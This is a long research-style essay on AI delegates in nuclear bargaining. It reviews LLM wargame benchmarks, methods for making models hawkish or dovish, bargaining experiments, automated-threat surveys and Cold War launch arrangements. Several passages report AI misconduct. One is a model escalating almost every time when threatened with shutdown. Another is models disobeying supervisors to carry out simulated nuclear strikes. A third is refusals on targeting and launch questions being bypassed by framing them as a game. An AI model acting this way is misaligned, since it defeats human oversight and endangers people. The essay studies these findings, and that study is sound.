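A wargame rarely repeats the same situation, so it can't easily show whether a model would make the same choice twice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by asking eight models 9,514 questions five times each, with the answer options in a different order each time. This produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers made the questions by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations.

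In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state. It could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

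The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Gemini did so on 72 percent and DeepSeek on 25 percent. On 24 percent of the questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

A delegate that sometimes accepts a low offer weakens a commitment, just as officials do if they sometimes veto the delegate's refusals. In the running example, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that A's delegate would accept 30 lowers the highest demand that holds by 4 points, so a delegate that gave in one time in four could hold out for 60 rather than 70. The benchmark did not include bargaining, so it gives no estimate of how often a delegate would give in, but its results are a reason not to assume that a delegate never would.

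Developers could reduce random variation by running the model 100 times on each decision and acting on the most common answer. They could also lower its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Jensen and colleagues used a fairly high temperature of 1. But neither step would help if the model's most common answer changed with details that shouldn't matter.

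A model that is dovish on one issue may be hawkish on another. Gemini chose to do nothing in 58 percent of its escalation answers, more than any other model, but refused to cooperate in 69 percent of its arms control answers. A government that picked Gemini as a dove because of its escalation answers would probably have found it uncooperative in a negotiation over missile limits.

### Small changes that alter the answer

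Four tests, or two versions of the same test, gave very different results for GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the most extreme result.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
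| Touchent | Last move of a board game | 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one of Payne's games offered many chances to use nuclear weapons. Even so, they make AI look either dovish or extremely hawkish, depending on the test.

Touchent told each model in the game that its leaders expected it to win. The model's opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory. Five of the nine models launched in most or nearly all runs. The other four were more hesitant, and the language they were questioned in affected their decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

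The language the model reasoned in had the largest effect. When Touchent added an instruction to the English question telling Claude to do all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. With "Japanese" in place of "English", the rate was 37 percent. Few people would expect an instruction about the working language to make a model so much more willing to launch.

A model's choices also depend on which country it represents. In the benchmark, the average rate of nuclear choices was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. In a sample they read by hand, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a government could not rely on a model's published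 score, because the model might behave differently when working for that government. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a larger framing effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Escalatory moves, such as military posturing and economic pressure, made up 10.7 percent of choices in the basic version. The share rose to 28.6 percent when the text presented American coercion as a real possibility, and was 10.9 percent when the text stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

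The framing also changed which models looked hawkish. On Adl and Williams's escalation index, Kimi K2.6 was among the three mildest models in the basic version and the most aggressive under the coercion framing. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Adl and Williams class 1,160 of their 3,615 archived games as mock runs, in which a stand-in program replaced the real model. Their main results use the 2,572 games in English, including 317 mock runs.

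An earlier paper by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), found less escalation. It tested whether models take more risks when a problem describes losses instead of gains, as people tend to. They did, but in three geopolitical scenarios in English, they chose the option to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. Describing losses moved them from negotiating towards matching the rival's move, and almost never beyond that.

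### Tests of newer models

Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. Tests of the newest models are fewer and less thorough, but they suggest the same conclusion.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal experiment on a personal blog, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 decide whether to destroy a missile battery. The strike would save 1,000 civilians on its own side and kill 1,000 on the enemy's. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States but never struck the United States when it played China, although only the names in the text differed. If both sides in a crisis used this model, one might have a hawk and the other a dove, although neither had asked for one. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, which are from the same company.

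Another of Fitoussi's scenarios put an AI in charge of a minor naval incident. All five models de-escalated every time. Fitoussi then added one sentence saying parliament would permanently shut the AI down that night if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and the other models barely changed. So an AI may act as if it had something to lose even if nobody designed it to. A's officials could easily make such a threat to a delegate that kept conceding, without realising that it might make the delegate hawkish.

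Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test of military targeting from aerial pictures. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, usually complied, and the people they selected were often civilians. Models that refused complied once the testers led them to believe it was a game. Touchent had similarly used a board game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons but would answer as players.

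Wargame results are harder to interpret if models behave differently when they believe a crisis is real. A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game might refuse to in a real crisis, and a model that passes a test might behave worse if someone convinced it that a real crisis was a game. A rival with access to the delegate's messages would have a reason to attempt that deception.

Reading a model's explanations is only a partial remedy. In Fitoussi's test, Claude never mentioned the enemy's nationality when it justified its choices. When playing the United States, it argued that failing to act would invite more attacks, and when playing China, it cited the laws of war. But Touchent found that Claude's writing did track its choices. In the English runs where Claude was winning easily, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not.

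### Installing a disposition

A state that wants a hawkish or dovish delegate does not have to accept a model's defaults. The simplest way to change them is to write instructions that the model reads before anything else. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a version of the 2024 wargame, with ten runs of each variant. It used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case.

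| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | none |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Each added instruction was under 50 words. The instruction to think about de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions to zero, although the simulated nations still escalated somewhat. Elbaum and Panter conclude that warnings against using such models in national security are premature. Their results come from a single model, which they only tried to make milder.

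*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which each AI agent represents a member of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and has its own hawkish or dovish beliefs. The system is meant to predict the committee's decisions, not to test whether an agent would keep its views under pressure.

Describing a character to a model may affect its behavior less than setting it a task. Payne's leader profiles described one side as cautious and the other as fond of risk, yet each model kept its own style in both roles. Elbaum and Panter changed what the model had to think about, League and Dawson changed what it was trying to achieve, and both changes had large effects. The studies used different models and games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

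Instructions are easy to write and anyone can read them, but a model may not follow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and carried out simulated nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned at greater length were no safer. A language model also receives both its instructions and the rival's messages as text, so a cleverly worded message from B can weaken the effect of A's instructions.

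A second method is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A's developers could write thousands of imaginary crises in which the delegate refuses every offer below 60 and accepts every offer of 60 or more. Training would adjust the model's weights until it answered the same way. The disposition would no longer depend on a paragraph that someone could delete, but nobody could identify it by inspecting the weights. The disposition might also fail to carry over to a crisis unlike the examples.

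Companies already use a form of this method to make their models more agreeable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Elbaum and Panter point out that GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most in the 2024 wargames, was the only one without this training. Because this is only one model, it is weak evidence that training can make a model more dovish.

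Payne suspects that the same training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and that it sets a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. Even when GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline, the most extreme move it chose was a final nuclear warning, one step short of all-out war. Payne could not confirm this explanation without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If Payne is right, a state that bought a commercial model and instructed it to be hawkish might get a delegate that backed down in most situations and escalated sharply in a few.

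A third method, *activation steering*, changes neither the instructions nor the weights. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Developers record these while the model reads crisis decisions written by hardliners, and again while it reads conciliatory ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. When the model is in use, they add a multiple of it to the activations, h, at one of the layers:

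h′ = h + c × v

A positive c pushes the model towards the hardliners and a negative one towards the conciliators. A could adjust c in a second, which is convenient for A but worrying for B.

Steering is also imprecise. A needs a delegate that refuses 59 and accepts 60, but steering a model towards hardline answers in general may make it more likely to refuse both. Steering too strongly can also make its output incoherent.

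### Whether it lasts

None of the wargames or benchmarks above tested a model through a long crisis after fine-tuning or steering it to be hawkish. The evidence on whether dispositions persist therefore comes from models acting on their defaults or on instructions.

In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, the effect of the instruction to think about de-escalation seems to have weakened with time. The instruction cut escalation by 57 percent over the whole game, which lasted only 14 simulated days, but by about 42 percent on the last day, when the escalation score was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it.

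*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had played four crisis simulations as part of their courses. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, although the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. The students' choices became more severe too, so some of the shift was probably a response to events. ChatGPT's choices changed comparatively little, and Mistral's changed most. A test of only the first round would have missed these differences.

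*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists "role collapse" as one of five ways wargames run by language models fail. Matlin argues that such wargames should not guide military planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Scale AI, which helped build the nuclear benchmark, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

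A disposition also has to persist across new versions of the model. The parallels Payne draws with earlier models suggest that a company's models may keep a recognisable style, but Fitoussi's results differed between three Claude models. A government that replaced its delegate's underlying model every year would have to reinstall and retest the disposition each time, and convince its rival again.

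A safer design would keep the demand in ordinary code and use the model only to estimate what an offer is worth. The demand would then stay fixed at 60, but the estimates would still vary. Suppose they are off by up to 5 in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the code accepts any offer that the model values at 60 or more. B can't be sure that the system will accept an offer of 60, so its best choice is to offer 62.5, which the system accepts three times in four. A then averages about 54, counting the wars that follow rejected offers.

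A would do better to set the code's threshold at 55. B would then offer 60, because that is the smallest offer certain to pass, and there would be no war. A would get the 60 it wanted by allowing for the model's errors in advance. To do this, both A and B must know how large those errors are in a real crisis.

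## Whether people yield to delegates and automated threats

A delegate that refuses anything below 60 helps A only if B's decision-makers respond by offering 60. In theory they do, because keeping 40 is better for B than a war worth 30. But real people may resent a demand they think unfair, or doubt that a machine is in charge. Economists have studied such reactions in laboratories, mostly with small sums of money. The closest test of an automated military threat is a set of surveys in Britain, one of them with members of parliament.

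### Human delegates in the laboratory

Many of the experiments use the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both usually get nothing. B's final offer to A in the standing example has the same form, except that a refusal leads to war. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average and that responders are very likely to reject 20 percent or less, although a responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer. People already carry out some threats that cost them money, so a delegate has less to add.

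In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had delegates play for one side or the other. As theory predicts, responders gained from using a delegate when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. When the incentives were hidden, responders' share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer. The theory of secret contracts predicts no change here. If B reasoned as these proposers did, a secret hawk would be even worse for A than the theory predicts, because B might offer less than 30 and the hawk would respond by going to war.

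Proposers also gained by sending delegates, whether delegation was required or optional. A proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer does not need a commitment device, so something else must have made responders accept less. Plausibly, they did so because refusing would also hurt the delegate. If so, responders might be less willing to accept low offers from an AI delegate, which has no pay to lose.

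Delegation had drawbacks in other experiments. People who bargain face to face in a laboratory usually reach an efficient deal, yet real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining Through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) argued that this is because agents conduct most real negotiations. In their experiment, they found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals did. This fits the models in which two hawkish delegates ruin a deal, although agents can also fail for other reasons, such as misunderstanding what their principals want.

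Agents can also be softer than their principals. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the work. These agents offered responders significantly more than principals did when making their own offers. Choy and colleagues think their result differs from earlier ones partly because of the agents' contracts and the responders' power to reject offers. A government that rewarded its delegate for reaching agreements could end up with a more dovish delegate than it intended.

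People also seem readier to appoint hawks than doves. In Potters and Yang (2019), *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, principals set their agents' incentives before the agents played. Principals chose competitive incentives in games where aggression makes the other side retreat, as theory predicts, but they did not choose the cooperative incentives that theory recommends when aggression provokes aggression. Governments that behaved the same way would pass up a dovish delegate in crises driven by fear, where one could help most.

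### Minimum demands that nobody can withdraw

Chlaß and Miettinen gave responders something much like a delegate with a fixed demand. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder first announced a minimum share, and the rules blocked any offer below it. A proposer who cares only about money will settle for 2 euros, so the responder should demand 10.

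No responder demanded 10, and even at the end of the experiment the average demand in this version was an estimated 6.7. In the standing example, that is like setting a delegate to demand about 57 when B would pay 70. Proposers mostly gave way to these modest demands. By the last round, responders earned an estimated 5.9 euros, compared with 3.6 in an ordinary ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same in both. The responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed, as agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game.

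Fairness alone does not explain the moderate demands, because proposers in the ordinary game had a similar advantage and used it to claim much more. Chlaß and Miettinen think people reward an opponent who leaves them some freedom of choice and punish one who takes it away. Responders who expected this had good reason to ask for less. Leaders may react the same way. B might refuse a demand of 65 out of resentment, even though it would get 35 by accepting and 30 by going to war.

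In another version, both players could announce binding minimums at the same time, which risked a clash. Nearly all of them eventually demanded about half, and agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game. A race to commit therefore need not prevent agreement. But these players could practise for 16 rounds, and the even split of 12 euros was obvious. Two states that dispute an island or an alliance may not agree on what an even split would be.

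Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that bears on the human veto. Responders chose a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. They often chose a penalty smaller than the minimum, which did not fully bind them, just as delegating to an AI does not fully bind a person who can easily veto its decisions. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to bind, so they could tell a firm commitment from a weak one.

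The same experiment gives a reason to worry about commitment races. In theory, a player who learns that the other side has already committed should give way. Before making their own choice, some responders knew whether the proposer had committed, but this did not change how they committed.

### Bargaining with an AI agent

The delegates in these experiments were people or simple rules. Research on AI delegates is newer, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using the same language model in a trading game, which 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and had a private value for them. Over nine turns, players proposed trades and accepted or declined them.

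Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not overrule it. On each turn, players decided privately whether to use the help.

| Help available | Share of the possible gains that groups achieved | Participants who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
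| None | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Groups did best when they had access to the delegate, but the evidence is not strong. The difference from groups without AI is not statistically significant at the usual threshold after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

The delegate did well by offering generous trades, which were larger and less even than those people proposed. Players who accepted them gained more, while the delegate's owner gained slightly less from each accepted trade on average. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to benefit when their group had access to it. These results are weak evidence about whether people yield to a hawk, because the delegate was looking for profitable trades and nobody else could see who was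 using it.

The experiment gives better evidence of what people are willing to delegate. Players with access to the delegate used it for 49 percent of their offers but only 26 percent of their replies to others' offers, and its use for replies declined as the game went on. Leaders with the same preferences would let an AI system draft proposals but decide for themselves whether to accept offers, which would give them no commitment.

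### A nuclear threat run by a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether an automated threat frightens people more than the same threat from a leader. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

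Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would decide instead, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

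Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support Britain crossing it with other NATO forces, which measures whether the threat works. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times.

| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
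|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | About 39% for both threats |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 percent of participants who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about Putin's control. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Some of them probably thought Russia was bluffing, and Britain is bound by treaty to help defend Estonia. The effects did not depend consistently on how hawkish participants were or how much they said they knew about AI.

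For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was too uncertain to count as evidence. People may therefore find an automated threat more believable even when nobody has ruled out a human veto, which would help a government that wanted to make the threat and still be able to back out. But members of parliament (MPs) read the same wording and did not find the automated threat any more believable.

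Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to cause a backlash, making people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. It had no such effect compared with a threat under Putin's control, perhaps because the invasion and the explicit threat had already alarmed everyone. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), includes a third group that read a vague threat with no mention of nuclear weapons. Compared with that group, people who read about the automated system saw Russia as more threatening, favoured more military spending and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. They also found the threat more credible, but so did people who read an explicit threat under Putin's control, so part of what a state gains by announcing an automated system may come from making an explicit threat.

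### Fear of an accident

Greater fear of accidents in the first study undercuts the simplest explanation of why people backed down. In Malis's formula, a rival is deterred only by how much crossing the line adds to the chance of an attack. Automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not, so crossing the line added no more to the risk than before. Someone who weighed only these probabilities would have had no more reason to back down from the computer than from Putin.

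Yet more of the participants strongly opposed crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself push people to back down. This makes sense if participants expected Russia to switch the system off after the crisis, because backing down would then shorten the danger. If the system stayed on, backing down would leave much of the danger in place, and NATO might prefer to destroy the system, an option the survey did not offer.

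### Why members of parliament were readier to back down

Even more oddly, the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was in charge, although they thought the automated and human-controlled threats equally likely to end in a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One explanation is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as one can with a person. The paper compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could bring eternal damnation. But uncertainty about the odds does not by itself make a threat worse. Suppose an MP thinks the chance that the computer will launch is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent. The overall chance is still 39 percent, the same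 as for Putin. The MP has more reason to back down only if unknown odds are worse than known ones. Many people do feel that way, but by Pascal's reasoning the MPs should also have backed down from Putin, since a 39 percent chance of nuclear attack is already enormous.

The other explanation is that MPs may have felt they could more easily justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. That would account for why they backed down without finding the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested both explanations after seeing the results, and both depend on the technology being new. If either is right, the effect could weaken after the first few automated threats.

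The study's design may also have contributed. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order, and could see that the computer was the only difference. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports such designs, but participants who see both versions can still guess what the researchers expect. A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is about ten people. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 2 percent, or about 6 percent after a standard correction for the study's three outcomes.

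*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article about the surveys, describes the effects as "meaningful but modest". It also acknowledges that the MPs' unchanged estimates may reflect a real difficulty in making automated threats credible.

### What the participants took for granted

A real government would seldom be as certain that the system existed as participants in the scenario were, because its rival might be bluffing. If the effect on credibility shrinks in proportion to belief, a government that saw a 50% chance that the system was real would raise its estimated probability of a launch by about 6 points instead of 12.

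Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim of automation would be more believable from a state that was losing on the battlefield, or from an autocrat known to distrust the military. Public statements would also help by putting the leader's reputation at stake, as would a record of truthful claims. They argue that even partial belief might make a rival consider backing down. That is plausible for a nuclear threat, where a small increase in risk matters greatly, but less likely in a dispute over a fishing ground.

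The system in the survey was also a fixed trigger, with no offers to weigh and no disposition that a government could make more hawkish or dovish. The study therefore tested whether people fear a threat more when a machine controls it, and did not compare machines with different preferences. The human in charge was Putin, whose willingness to take risks the participants already knew from the war in Ukraine. A hawkish system might make more difference for a state whose leaders everyone expected to back down, such as A in the standing example, but the surveys did not include such a state.

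### A direct test

A test of the whole idea would vary only the delegate's disposition. Participants could play B and divide 100 euros with A, knowing that a refusal would leave each side with 30. One group would make an offer to a person free to accept anything. Other groups would face an AI delegate that demanded 40 or 60, or a human delegate with the same instructions. If people respond as the theory assumes, offers should rise from 30 to the delegate's demand, whether the delegate is a person or a machine. If they behave more like the students in Jena, they might offer about half, whatever the delegate demanded, and some would refuse a demand of 60 even at a loss.

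Further groups could test the conditions that earlier sections identified. One group would know that a delegate existed but not what it demanded, which should leave offers at 30. Another would know that A could overrule the delegate by paying 10 euros, so no demand above 40 should hold. A third would see a record in which the delegate had sometimes accepted less than it demanded. Researchers would have to record both what participants offered and what they expected the delegate to do, because the British surveys found that belief and behaviour can change separately.

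Testing dovish delegates would require a different game, in which each side might attack out of fear. Participants would learn that the other side's AI system never attacked first, and the test would measure whether more of them then chose to wait. A later stage could let participants choose their own delegates, since Potters and Yang's results suggest that many would reject a dovish delegate that could have helped them.

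Stakes of a few euros cannot reproduce the fear of war, so researchers would also need to run the test with officials in simulated crises. Finding enough officials would be hard, since the House of Commons, for example, has only 650 members. If about half of those facing an ordinary threat would stand firm, a study in which each person saw only one version would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point difference.

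## Automatic response in practice: past systems, accidents and present limits

No government has announced that it will let an AI system decide whether to go to war. The closest precedents are Cold War arrangements for striking back if a nuclear attack killed a country's leaders or cut them off. The United States gave some commanders authority in advance, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system. Both governments kept these arrangements secret, but a state that delegates a decision to frighten its rival should let the rival know.

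### Commanders with advance authority

By 1956 US policy allowed the president to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance, as Wellerstein (2020) records in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*. Late that year President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking US territory. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the commanders of US forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. These commanders could act if an attack left no time to consult the president or made consultation impossible. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives this chronology.

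Eisenhower worked hard to narrow the wording. In 1958 he objected to one draft because letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The final version covered only major attacks, and the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told commanders to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

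But the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear ones. A president in Washington might have hesitated to do that, and Soviet leaders could guess that he might. The threat would have been more believable from a general who was losing an army, if Soviet leaders had known that the general could make the decision himself.

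Eisenhower kept the instructions secret. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. Eisenhower delegated so that retaliation would remain possible if he was dead or out of reach. He was not looking for commanders bolder than himself, since he trusted them not to go beyond their instructions.

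Soviet planners may have guessed that such an arrangement existed, since without one a single strike on Washington might have prevented any reply. This illustrates Katz's argument that others can predict a secret arrangement when there is an ordinary reason to have it. But they could not have learned which attacks the instructions covered by guessing.

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, although his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war without reaching him first. The instructions were therefore in force during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, but the next year he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version. During the 1964 election campaign,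 some people proposed giving commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without first reaching the president, partly to impress Moscow. Several commanders had already held that authority secretly for more than four years.

The secret partly leaked when Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned commanders on field trips for the White House and the Defense Department, described the arrangement to journalists during Jimmy Carter's presidency. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* reported that in 1960 a major in South Korea had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt able to order them into action. If Ellsberg's account is right, officers well below the few commanders Eisenhower had chosen believed they could act alone.

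### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand, came into service in the mid-1980s. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, brought it to public attention after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. Together with later accounts by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), and by Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, it gives roughly this sequence:

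1. In a crisis, the general staff switched the system on by sending a special radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors found them, the system tried to contact the high command and waited for a set time. If the high command answered, the system shut off.
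4. If nobody answered, authority to launch passed to a few relatively junior officers in a bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Command rockets then flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting orders that could fire the remaining missiles without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair reports that the first was a command rocket that had sent the second its launch order.

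People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces disagree about the fourth step. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 1992 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the system would fire every surviving missile without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design the automatic trigger, told the same interviewers that the high command had rejected it and that it "was never realized". He added that Korobushin had advised against it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that other former officials also disagreed. One general said the Soviets had stopped developing the trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said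 it was deployed but would be activated only in a crisis.

The disagreement affects whether Perimeter is a precedent for an AI delegate. If officers made the final decision, the Soviet Union had delegated authority to people who might refuse, much as Eisenhower had. Only a fully automatic version would have removed human choice at the moment of launch, and the evidence that one ever operated is contradictory.

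Perimeter could not deter the United States while it was secret. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized this problem with a Soviet doomsday machine that fails to deter because nobody has announced it. George Shultz, who was US secretary of state when Perimeter came into service, never heard about it while in office. Thompson attributes the silence to Soviet officials' secrecy, which extended even to their own arms negotiators, and to their fear that the Americans would find ways to disable or trick the system.

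The third reason is that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. They believed that if warning systems reported incoming missiles, they might have only about ten minutes to retaliate before they died, even though the report could be wrong. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether any missiles landed, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Perimeter could restrain them in this way without the enemy knowing about it. But Thompson's account relies on Soviet sources recalling their motives years later, and they might prefer to remember a doomsday machine as a precaution against error.

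The United States, by contrast, told the Soviets that it kept a command post in the air around the clock, so they would know that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation. But Korobushin, a senior Soviet officer, listed flying command centres among the American actions that had made him fear an imminent attack. The Soviet Union copied the idea, and Korobushin said its version was better.

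Russia now speaks of Perimeter much more openly. Senior officials described it as combat-ready in 2011 and as improved in 2018. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news item in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said Russia had modernised the system and warned that it might adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States put missiles in Europe. Perimeter is therefore probably more useful as a threat today than it was during the Cold War.

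### Leaving something to chance

A government can threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. Schelling's chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still put its forces on alert or send ships into disputed waters, knowing that it could lose control of events.

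Suppose that war would leave both A and B with −1,000 instead of 30, and B offers A 30. A's threat to fight is not believable, because A would lose 1,030 by carrying it out. But A could refuse to settle for a while and let the confrontation continue, with a 2 percent chance that it turns into war by itself. If A then gave in, B would average about 49, slightly less than the 50 it would get by agreeing to an even split now. A would lose only about 21 on average by carrying out this threat. A still needs a reason to do so, but a modest penalty for backing down might be enough.

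An AI delegate could run such a risk more steadily than nervous leaders could. But for the threat to work well, conceding must reduce the danger to B. If the system might launch by mistake even after B concedes, B gains less safety by conceding. Some British survey participants, for example, thought the automated threat was more likely to cause an accident.

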